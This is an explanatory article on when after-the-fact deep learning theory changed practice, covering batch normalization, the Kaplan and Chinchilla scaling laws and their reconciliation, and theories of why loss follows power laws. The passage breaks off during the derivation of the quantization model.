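# When after-the-fact theory of deep learning changed what practitioners did

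## Telling a theory that changed practice from one that redescribed it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits very large mathematical functions, called neural networks, to data. A network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs numbers, such as the probability that the picture shows a cat. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Theorists try to explain why this works as well as it does and to predict what will happen when an engineer changes something. Most of the theory came after the methods it describes, and it changed what engineers did in some cases but not others.

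### How engineers train a network

Training starts from random weights and a loss, the number that training tries to lower. For a language model the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The gradient gives, for each weight, the amount by which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

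θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A low rate wastes computation, and a rate that is too high can make the loss diverge. Going through all the data for every step would take too much computation, so engineers estimate the gradient from a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a better estimate but takes more computation. The learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters, settings chosen before training.

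A low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will work on new data. Hanada (2026) warns in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a network could simply memorize all its data points and fail on new ones. This is overfitting, and engineers detect it by testing the network on data they have held back. One common way to reduce it is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step.

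Language models are usually pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then trained further with rewards. In reward training, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and supply the score. For a loosely defined quality such as helpfulness, engineers first train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then use its output as the score.

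### Regularity, explanation and prescription

A baker notices that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen. That is a regularity, a pattern found by measurement, whether or not anyone knows why it holds. The explanation is that yeast ferments sugar faster when warm and so gives off more gas. An explanation accounts for the pattern, and we can derive the pattern from it. "Put the bowl by the stove" is a prescription, a rule of action.

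A baker who notices that dough rises faster in a warm place can put the bowl by the stove without knowing why it works, and people baked good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Knowing the cause helps in conditions the baker hasn't tried. Enough heat kills yeast, so someone who understands the cause can predict that a very hot place will stop the rise, without ruining a batch to find out. A baker who believed that warmth lets friendly spirits into the dough would also have put the bowl by the stove and made equally good bread, so the bread would not have been evidence for the spirits.

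Accounts of deep learning often fail to distinguish these three. An engineer may follow a measured curve and credit theory, or a method may work and people then trust its inventors' explanation because it did. Four questions help to separate the cases.

1. Does a document show somebody making a decision on the strength of the theory? A research paper, a model's technical report or a company policy will do. A polite citation in an introduction will not.
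2. Does the theory yield a prediction that nobody could have read off the existing measurements? If extending a measured curve gives the same rule, the credit belongs to the regularity.
3. Did the prediction come before the test? An explanation built around a known result will fit that result.
4. Would plain trial and error have led to the same choice? Nobody can rerun history, so this is the hardest to answer, and cost is the best guide. If a few cheap experiments would have found the setting, the theory saved little. If a single attempt takes most of the computing budget, searching by trial is hardly an option.

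### Batch normalization

Batch normalization succeeded as a method, but its explanation failed. Each layer of a deep network receives its inputs from the layers below, so the distribution of those inputs shifts as the lower layers change at every training step. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) named this "internal covariate shift" and blamed it for slow training. Researchers already knew that a network trains faster when its inputs have zero mean and unit variance, so Ioffe and Szegedy proposed imposing the same condition on the inputs to each layer.

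For each unit in a layer, the method takes the unit's values over the current batch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value x by

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The layer then passes on γx̂ + β. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can undo the normalization wherever that lowers the loss. The explanation shaped the design. Ioffe and Szegedy normalized before the nonlinear function and not after it, because they expected the values there to be closer to a bell curve, which a fixed mean and variance would hold steady.

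Normalization made training much faster. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, an unnormalized network called Inception took 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Normalization alone cut that to 13.3 million. With five times the original learning rate and several other adjustments, it fell to 2.1 million. A version with thirty times the original rate took 2.7 million steps to reach 72.2% but eventually reached 74.8%. When Ioffe and Szegedy gave the unnormalized network the fivefold rate, its weights grew to infinity.

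None of this bears on whether internal covariate shift was the reason normalization helped. Ioffe and Szegedy's evidence for that was a plot from a small digit-recognition network, in which the inputs to a typical unit stayed steadier with normalization than without it. The normalized network also scored higher, but the plot could not show that the steadier inputs caused the higher score, because both changed at once. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made this their leading example of speculation presented as explanation. They pointed out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, and that a later paper had already repeated the idea as "well-known".

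Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the original explanation that batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained an image classifier in three versions: plain, normalized, and normalized with random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and its distribution changed at every step, so later layers received less stable inputs than those in the plain network. If the original explanation were right, this should have destroyed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the plain one. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

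Mean and variance could be the wrong measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried one closer to what training uses. They computed a layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers beneath it, and took the difference as the shift. By this measure, normalized networks shifted at least as much as plain ones, and often more. In 25-layer networks without nonlinear functions, the plain version showed almost no shift. The normalized version trained far better, even though its gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated.

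Their own explanation is that normalization makes the loss smoother. As they moved along the direction of a training step, the loss varied less than in a plain network and the gradient changed much less, early in training by close to a factor of a hundred. A gradient that stays accurate over a longer distance permits a larger step, which accounts for the higher learning rates. Part of the effect follows from algebra. For a batch of m examples, with gradients taken with respect to one unit's values, they proved that

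‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖∇L‖² − ⟨1, ∇L⟩²/m − ⟨∇L, x̂⟩²/m)

where L̂ is the loss with normalization and L the loss without it. The subtracted terms have a simple meaning. Normalization cancels any change that moves all of a unit's values up together or stretches them all in proportion, so the gradient loses its components in those directions. If σ is larger than γ, it shrinks further.

This replacement is better tested than the original, but it isn't settled. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to training the length and the direction of the weights separately. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) is more awkward for the smoothness account. It proved that the worst-case sensitivity of a batch-normalized network, to its inputs or to its weights, can grow exponentially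 with depth, even when no layer's weights stretch what passes through them. The two results are compatible, since Santurkar and colleagues measured the loss along the paths that training took and proved their bounds for one added layer at a time. But the newer result means that normalization does not always smooth the loss in deep networks.

The original explanation has a mixed record on the four questions. The document exists, and design choices in it rest on internal covariate shift. The idea also went beyond the known benefit of normalizing a network's inputs, though extending it to the inner layers was a short step. The explanation does badly on timing. The prediction that put it at real risk was that unsteady inputs should spoil the gain, and this was tested only three years later, when it failed.

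Trial and error might well have produced batch normalization too. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that Gülçehre and Bengio had described a similar layer in 2013, with a quite different aim. Santurkar and colleagues found that several other normalizations train networks about as well, even though they do not steady the distributions of layer inputs. They concluded that the method's success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

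The explanation that changed practice failed its test, and the better one redescribed a method that most engineers already used by default. They kept using it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) still calls batch normalization a default building block, and treats the two explanations as complementary but smoothness as easier to test. Newer architectures increasingly use relatives such as RMSNorm, which omit the centering step, as *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes. The older explanation is still taught, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tells students that without batch normalization later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target".

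### The alchemy dispute

Batch normalization also came up in a public argument about how much theory matters. In December 2017, the researchers Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, a growing stock of tricks that worked well but that few people understood.

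Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. By his account, the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would converge. He compared keeping to methods one can prove things about to looking for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that they fell somewhere else.

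The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, simple and controlled like those a physicist would run, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. They also admired batch normalization, but Rahimi had panicked on stage and skipped the sentence saying so. The noise experiment by Santurkar and colleagues, who cited the talk and thanked both speakers for comments, is the kind of experiment they wanted. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theory blog Windows on Theory, granted LeCun's point about practical goals but argued that the easiest cases are a sensible place to start for anyone who wants to understand the field.

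LeCun's history shows that theory tends to come late, but not what it does once it arrives. When CBMM (2020), a research center at MIT, asked a panel whether theory was relevant, its director, Tomaso Poggio, gave a similar example that also covered what followed the theory. Volta published his battery in 1800, and telegraphs, generators and motors followed without anyone understanding electricity. Maxwell's theory came about sixty years after the battery, and radio came after that. Lorenzo Rosasco, who works on learning theory, could not say on the same panel whether current deep learning theory was useful for deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the choice of topics, arguing that several much-studied puzzles hardly arise in real applications.

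In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the fullest recent defense of theory, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede to the skeptics that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that training remains "more alchemy than science". They expect this to change. Engineers can record every weight and gradient in a network, so the obstacle is complexity, not hidden machinery. Simon and Kunin's group thinks a theory of aggregate quantities such as the loss, in the style of mechanics in physics, is already taking shape. Much of it comes from networks that are easier to analyze (LeCun's street light), those without nonlinear functions and those of infinite width.

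One complaint is that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues answer that today's large networks are recent and that new sciences usually take decades. Some skeptics expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that whoever oversees those systems will need a theory that humans can follow. Others say that language models are too complicated, to which they respond that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole.

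Theory has changed practice in several ways. Developers use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data or computation, to decide how to divide a computing budget. Engineers can tune hyperparameters on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Theory also motivated some newer optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) and a method for tracing a model's behavior back to particular training examples.

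These examples differ in whether an explanation led to the practice. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss falls as a power law, so the scaling laws have guided budgets as an observed regularity, without an agreed explanation. The rules for carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones came from calculations about infinitely wide networks, so in that case the explanation led to the rules. Simon and colleagues grant, though, that this theory does not fully account for how well the rules work at the widths engineers use.

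## How scaling laws set model size and the amount of training data

Before training a large language model, a developer has to decide how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens of text it will see. Both cost computation. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition whenever the model processes a token, and working out the gradient takes about twice as much again. Training N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about

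C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget C, a model twice as large can see only half as much text. A developer can usually afford just one run at full size, so developers fit scaling laws to many small models and extend the trend.

### The first laws favored size

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource held a model back, the loss fell as a power of that resource:

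L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants, and the last formula assumes the best split between size and data. The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. But this trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

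"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size for a training computation budget C grew as C^0.73, which left C^0.27 for the data. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text. The paper suggested on this basis that "big models may be more important than big data."

This looks odd beside the exponents, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out. The exponent for data is the larger one, so a given percentage increase in data should help more than the same increase in parameters. The answer is that large models learn more from each token. The formula for L(D) describes models that have already got all they can from a limited dataset. To divide a budget, Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, for the loss after S training steps:

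L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so after a fairly short run, more steps help little, and extra computation helps more when used for a bigger model.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their own laws had to fail. They predicted that loss would keep falling as computation increased, but their rule added data so slowly that there would eventually be too little to reach the predicted loss. The two formulas began to contradict each other at roughly 10^24 operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

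OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, was already within that margin. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its kind. Kaplan, Brown and several others co-wrote both that paper and the scaling-law paper. According to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write that the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and of several later models. OpenAI followed the law's direction but not its exact numbers. At GPT-3's compute budget, the fitted formula gives a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one corrects for batch size.

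### The Chinchilla formula

Other developers built even larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, suspected that such models were too big for the amount of compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

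First they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of computation. Next they fixed nine budgets, trained a range of sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses. The bottom of the parabola marks the compute-optimal size, the one with the lowest loss for that budget. Their third method was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

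L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

The best split follows from calculus. Replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N, and set its derivative to zero. The result is

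αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more data. Solving for the two quantities gives

N_opt = G · (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) · (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, size and data should both grow as the square root of the budget.

The three methods gave values of a close to that, at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. These results imply that when developers double a model's size, they should roughly double its training data too.

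Theory had a small part in this. Hoffmann and colleagues took the three-term form from a standard way of dividing up error in learning theory, which also suggested that both exponents might be about one half. The fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28. Two exponents of one half would still have implied equal growth in model size and data, because a and b depend only on their ratio. But the theory gave no values for A and B, which developers needed to calculate a model size, so those values had to come from measurement.

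Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction. Training Gopher had taken 5.76 × 10^23 operations, and they estimated that the best size for that amount of computation was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%.

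The prediction came before the test, but the test didn't isolate the effect of model size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and stored its weights more precisely during training, and these two changes together helped when Hoffmann and colleagues tried them on a small model. They avoided this problem in a smaller comparison, where they trained two models with the same settings and 10^21 operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, the size Kaplan's law favored, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

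### The published constants give the wrong model

A reader who puts the published numbers into the formula does not get Chinchilla. The paper prints A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, a is 0.28/0.62, or about 0.452, and G is about 1.34. For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22, so

N_opt ≈ 1.34 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.452 ≈ 32 billion

That leaves about 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 per parameter. Chinchilla had more than twice as many parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

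Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. They then refitted the formula and found two separate faults.

One was the rounding of β, which is 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file but 0.28 in the printed paper. Because D is so large, this change raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded values give a model of about 40 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann and colleagues reported from this method.

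The other fault made the fitting program stop too soon. The program was supposed to adjust the constants until the formula's total error over all the runs stopped shrinking, but Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger an early stop. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this. A sign of the problem was the paper's suspiciously narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

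Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Gopher's budget, the three sets of constants compare with Chinchilla as follows:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
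| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The mistake did not harm Chinchilla, because Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen a size at the top of their range, based on their first two methods, which did not depend on the faulty fit. By the refitted formula, even a model of 32 billion parameters would have had a loss only about 0.007 above the best possible at that budget, compared with about 0.025 for Gopher's split between model size and data. Loss changes slowly near the optimum, so developers can miss the optimal size by a factor of two with little effect on the loss.

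### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan's and Chinchilla's scaling laws described the same kind of network doing the same task, yet Kaplan's led developers to build models several times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a model that stopped early never had its learning rate lowered properly, and its loss looked worse than it should have. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024 and found that it accounted for little of the difference between the two laws.

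Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the disagreement between the two laws came from how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in a model's vocabulary, because the trends then looked cleaner. The table makes up about half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but only a tiny share of a large model. Their count therefore grows faster than the total as models get larger, which makes the best model size seem to rise faster with computation than it does.

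Pearce and Song first checked this without training any models. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small as Kaplan's, and left embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent rose from 0.50 to 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which set of constants they used. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

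Porian and colleagues took the more expensive route. They rebuilt Kaplan's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
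| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Like the embedding table, it makes up a large share of a small model, but Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute it uses. They also gave every model the same 3,000 steps of warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. The smallest models passed their ideal stopping point before warmup ended, and the extra tokens they needed to finish it made small models appear to need more data than they did. The batch size was also the same for every model, and it was too large for the small ones, which got only a few hundred steps.

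The final row is the strongest evidence against the explanation based on learning-rate schedules, because Porian and colleagues got Chinchilla's exponent in those runs without ever lowering the learning rate.

The two studies differ on how much of the discrepancy they attribute to counting. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to allow for their batch size. Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected figure, and counting accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy. Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure and needed warmup and tuning as well to explain it. Both groups agree that the faults mattered because the models were small. At larger scale, the embeddings and the last layer become a negligible share of the model, and a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the training run.

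Kaplan's measurements were real, but they partly reflected the training setup. Nobody had a theory that predicted the right exponent, so they could not check the measured one until somebody paid for larger experiments. Chinchilla's rule turned out to be sound, although its inventors had misdiagnosed the error in Kaplan's work. Batch normalization had similarly remained useful after the first explanation of why it worked did not hold up.

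### Forecasting a run before paying for it

Developers also use scaling laws to predict how a large model will turn out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, the largest with a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computation, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate, although the fit used models with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

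GPT-4's training run was too large for OpenAI to tune directly, so it needed methods that behave the same way at every scale. A departure from the loss predicted by the scaling law is also an early sign of a fault in the run. The GPT-4 Technical Report doesn't disclose the model's size or the amount of training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a scaling law set them.

Meta published its sums. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company chose the size of its largest model. It had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than sixty times Gopher's. Engineers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. As Hoffmann and colleagues had done, they fitted a parabola at each budget and found the bottom. They then fitted a power law to the best number of tokens and extended it by a factor of almost four thousand.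 It gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. (The constants as printed, an exponent of 0.53 and a factor of 0.29, give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, so readers can't reproduce this optimum from the published numbers either.)

Meta's parabolas grew flatter as the compute budget rose, so a model slightly larger or smaller than the best size would perform almost as well. The company chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens based on the measured curve and the assumption that it would continue. Few published records show a scaling law setting a model's size so directly.

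Meta measured a scaling curve on its own data instead of borrowing a ratio, and its optimum works out to about 41 tokens per parameter, roughly twice Chinchilla's 20. The best ratio depends on the data and the training method, though many people treat 20 as fixed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as data quality improves.

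### Training past the optimum

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given training budget. That is the wrong target for a company that expects heavy use, because it also has to pay to run the model. Producing or reading a token takes about 2N operations, so a model that handles T tokens over its lifetime costs

6ND + 2NT

in total. The second term depends on size and not on how long the model trained. A smaller model that trains for longer can reach the same loss and cost less overall.

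Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the best model for Gopher's training compute has 72 billion parameters. A model half that size could match its loss by training on about 3.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 26% more computation. The smaller model then uses half as much computation for each token it processes, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2 trillion tokens of use, or a billion requests of 2,000 tokens each.

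Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) worked this out in detail in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and reached a similar figure. They concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla law suggests. They also trained 47 models to test how far this could go, and quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, they found that a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of data to model size overestimates how much the extra tokens help at extreme ratios.

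Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than was compute-optimal, saying that they then perform better for the same running cost. *UberWeb* (2026) lists how much data several recent small models were trained on. Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 for each parameter. LFM-2.5-1.2B was trained on 28 trillion, or about 24,000 for each. Training Qwen3-1.7B took more computation than training GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters. The compute-optimal model for that much computation would have about 57 billion parameters, according to the refitted formula.

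These developers still relied on the scaling laws' measured relation between model size, data and loss, but changed what they wanted to minimize. That relation leads to quite different choices of model size and amount of data for a laboratory that wants the lowest loss its training budget allows and a company that wants to run a model cheaply on millions of phones.

### From loss to benchmark scores

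People who use a model care whether it can write working code or answer a medical question, not what its loss is. A small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

OpenAI tried to forecast one such ability for GPT-4, solving the short programming problems in HumanEval, where a program checks each answer by running it. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training had finished. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The report shows the result for one of the easier groups, where the forecast was very accurate, and describes the others as almost as good. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method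 works only for problems that the small models can solve at least occasionally, because scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate.

Meta made the forecast in two steps. It first used training computation to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answer on a benchmark, then converted that probability into a score with an S-shaped curve. It fitted the curve to both the small models and the older, larger Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Meta extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in computation, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This is a good result, but ARC Challenge was nearly saturated by then. Llama 3 scored 96.9% on it after its final training, and because the curve flattens near 100%, the forecast had little room to be too low.

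*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If three wrong options share the rest equally, the model answers correctly, but if one wrong option has 50%, it answers incorrectly. A forecast of the score therefore also has to predict how probability shifts among the wrong options, which the loss doesn't measure. Researchers have also turned to tests in which the model writes out its answer, as in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025).

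Even forecasts of loss can be improved. Chinchilla's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, which treats their effects as independent. Kaplan and colleagues had put both inside one bracket, so that the benefit of more data depended on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two designs. Its formula and Chinchilla's did about equally well on the farthest extrapolation when fitted to a full set of runs. When they were fitted to a more limited selection, Chinchilla's error was about six times as large, so the choice of formula matters most to developers who can afford few experiments.

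Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't cover repeated data, because they repeated very little text within each training run. It also describes only pretraining, not the later training with rewards. A lower loss doesn't make a model safer, either. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. Chinchilla was a much better model, but its average score was 0.087, negligibly different from Gopher's 0.081.

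## Explanations of why loss follows power laws

Under a power law in model size, each doubling of the number of parameters cuts the loss by the same percentage. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, that is about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion as simple empirical laws. Newton later derived Kepler's laws from gravity. Researchers have proposed several explanations for scaling laws, but they disagree about what the exponent depends on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, still called the causes "poorly understood".

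An explanation has to account for both the shape of the curve and its exponent. Predicting a power law is only weak evidence for an explanation, because many different mechanisms produce one. Predicting the exponent is a much harder test, since it varies from about 0.076 for language to about 0.5 for some image classifiers. A good theory would let researchers calculate the exponent from something measured separately, before they fit the loss curve.

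One kind of power law is easy to explain. If a model's size stays fixed while the amount of training data, D, grows, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/D, because random variation between samples averages out. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) found this exponent of 1 across several networks and datasets. This doesn't explain the much smaller exponents of language models. The difficult case is when either model size or data is scarce and the other is plentiful.

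### The dimension of the data

A picture of a clock with one hand may have a million pixels, but a single number, the angle of the hand, determines all of them, so the set of such pictures has an intrinsic dimension of one. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that a network maps its data onto a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, then uses its parameters to divide the surface into small regions and fit a simple function in each.

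Suppose the manifold has d dimensions and the regions are cubes with sides of length s. Filling it takes about

N = s^(−d)

cubes, and the number of parameters grows in proportion. Networks with the most common nonlinear function, ReLU, compute functions made of flat pieces. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows as the square of the miss. Since s = N^(−1/d),

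L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

and the exponent is 4/d. In two dimensions, halving the side of every cube takes four times as many cubes. In 53 dimensions it takes 2^53 times as many, or nine quadrillion.

An exponent of 0.076 implies that language has a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53. Explaining the exponent with a dimension calculated from it would be circular, so Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension separately. They took the numbers in a trained network's final layer for thousands of inputs, treated each input's list of numbers as a point, and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The higher the dimension, the closer these two distances tend to be, so their ratio gives an estimate of the dimension.

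The theory did well when Sharma and Kaplan controlled the data. They trained "student" networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs, and the measured dimension was very close to 4 divided by the exponent. They also built a teacher that added two functions with separate inputs, one with three and one with six. A student can learn these separately, so the exponent should depend on the six-input function rather than on all nine inputs, and it did. Small image classifiers also fitted the formula well.

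The theory's prediction did not match the results for language. In a small version of GPT-2 the measured dimension was at least 90, which gives an exponent of 0.044 or less. Doubling such a model would then cut the loss by at most about 3%, compared with the measured 5%. Sharma and Kaplan pointed out that this doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is strictly a lower limit: data with a simple structure is easier to fit than its dimension suggests. But a lower limit that far from the measured value is a weak prediction. Their method of measuring dimension also becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually gives too low a figure, so the true dimension may be above 90, which would widen the gap.

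The figure of 53 is doubtful because the theory describes the loss above the unavoidable minimum, and Kaplan's formula had no term for that minimum. The refitted Chinchilla formula has one, and its exponent for model size, 0.348, implies a dimension of about 11, which is even further from 90.

Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data and found the exponent's relation to 4/d "less clear" on standard image datasets. But they found support for the broader idea that the inputs determine the exponent. Merging the hundred classes of an image dataset into a few broad ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it markedly.

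### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from what a model has to know. Finishing "Once upon a" takes one piece of knowledge, and continuing a numbered list takes another. They called these pieces quanta and assumed that a model either has one or lacks it, that training picks up the most frequently used ones first, and that the k-th most common is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n then pays extra loss on everything that needs the rest:

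L − L_∞ ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α/α

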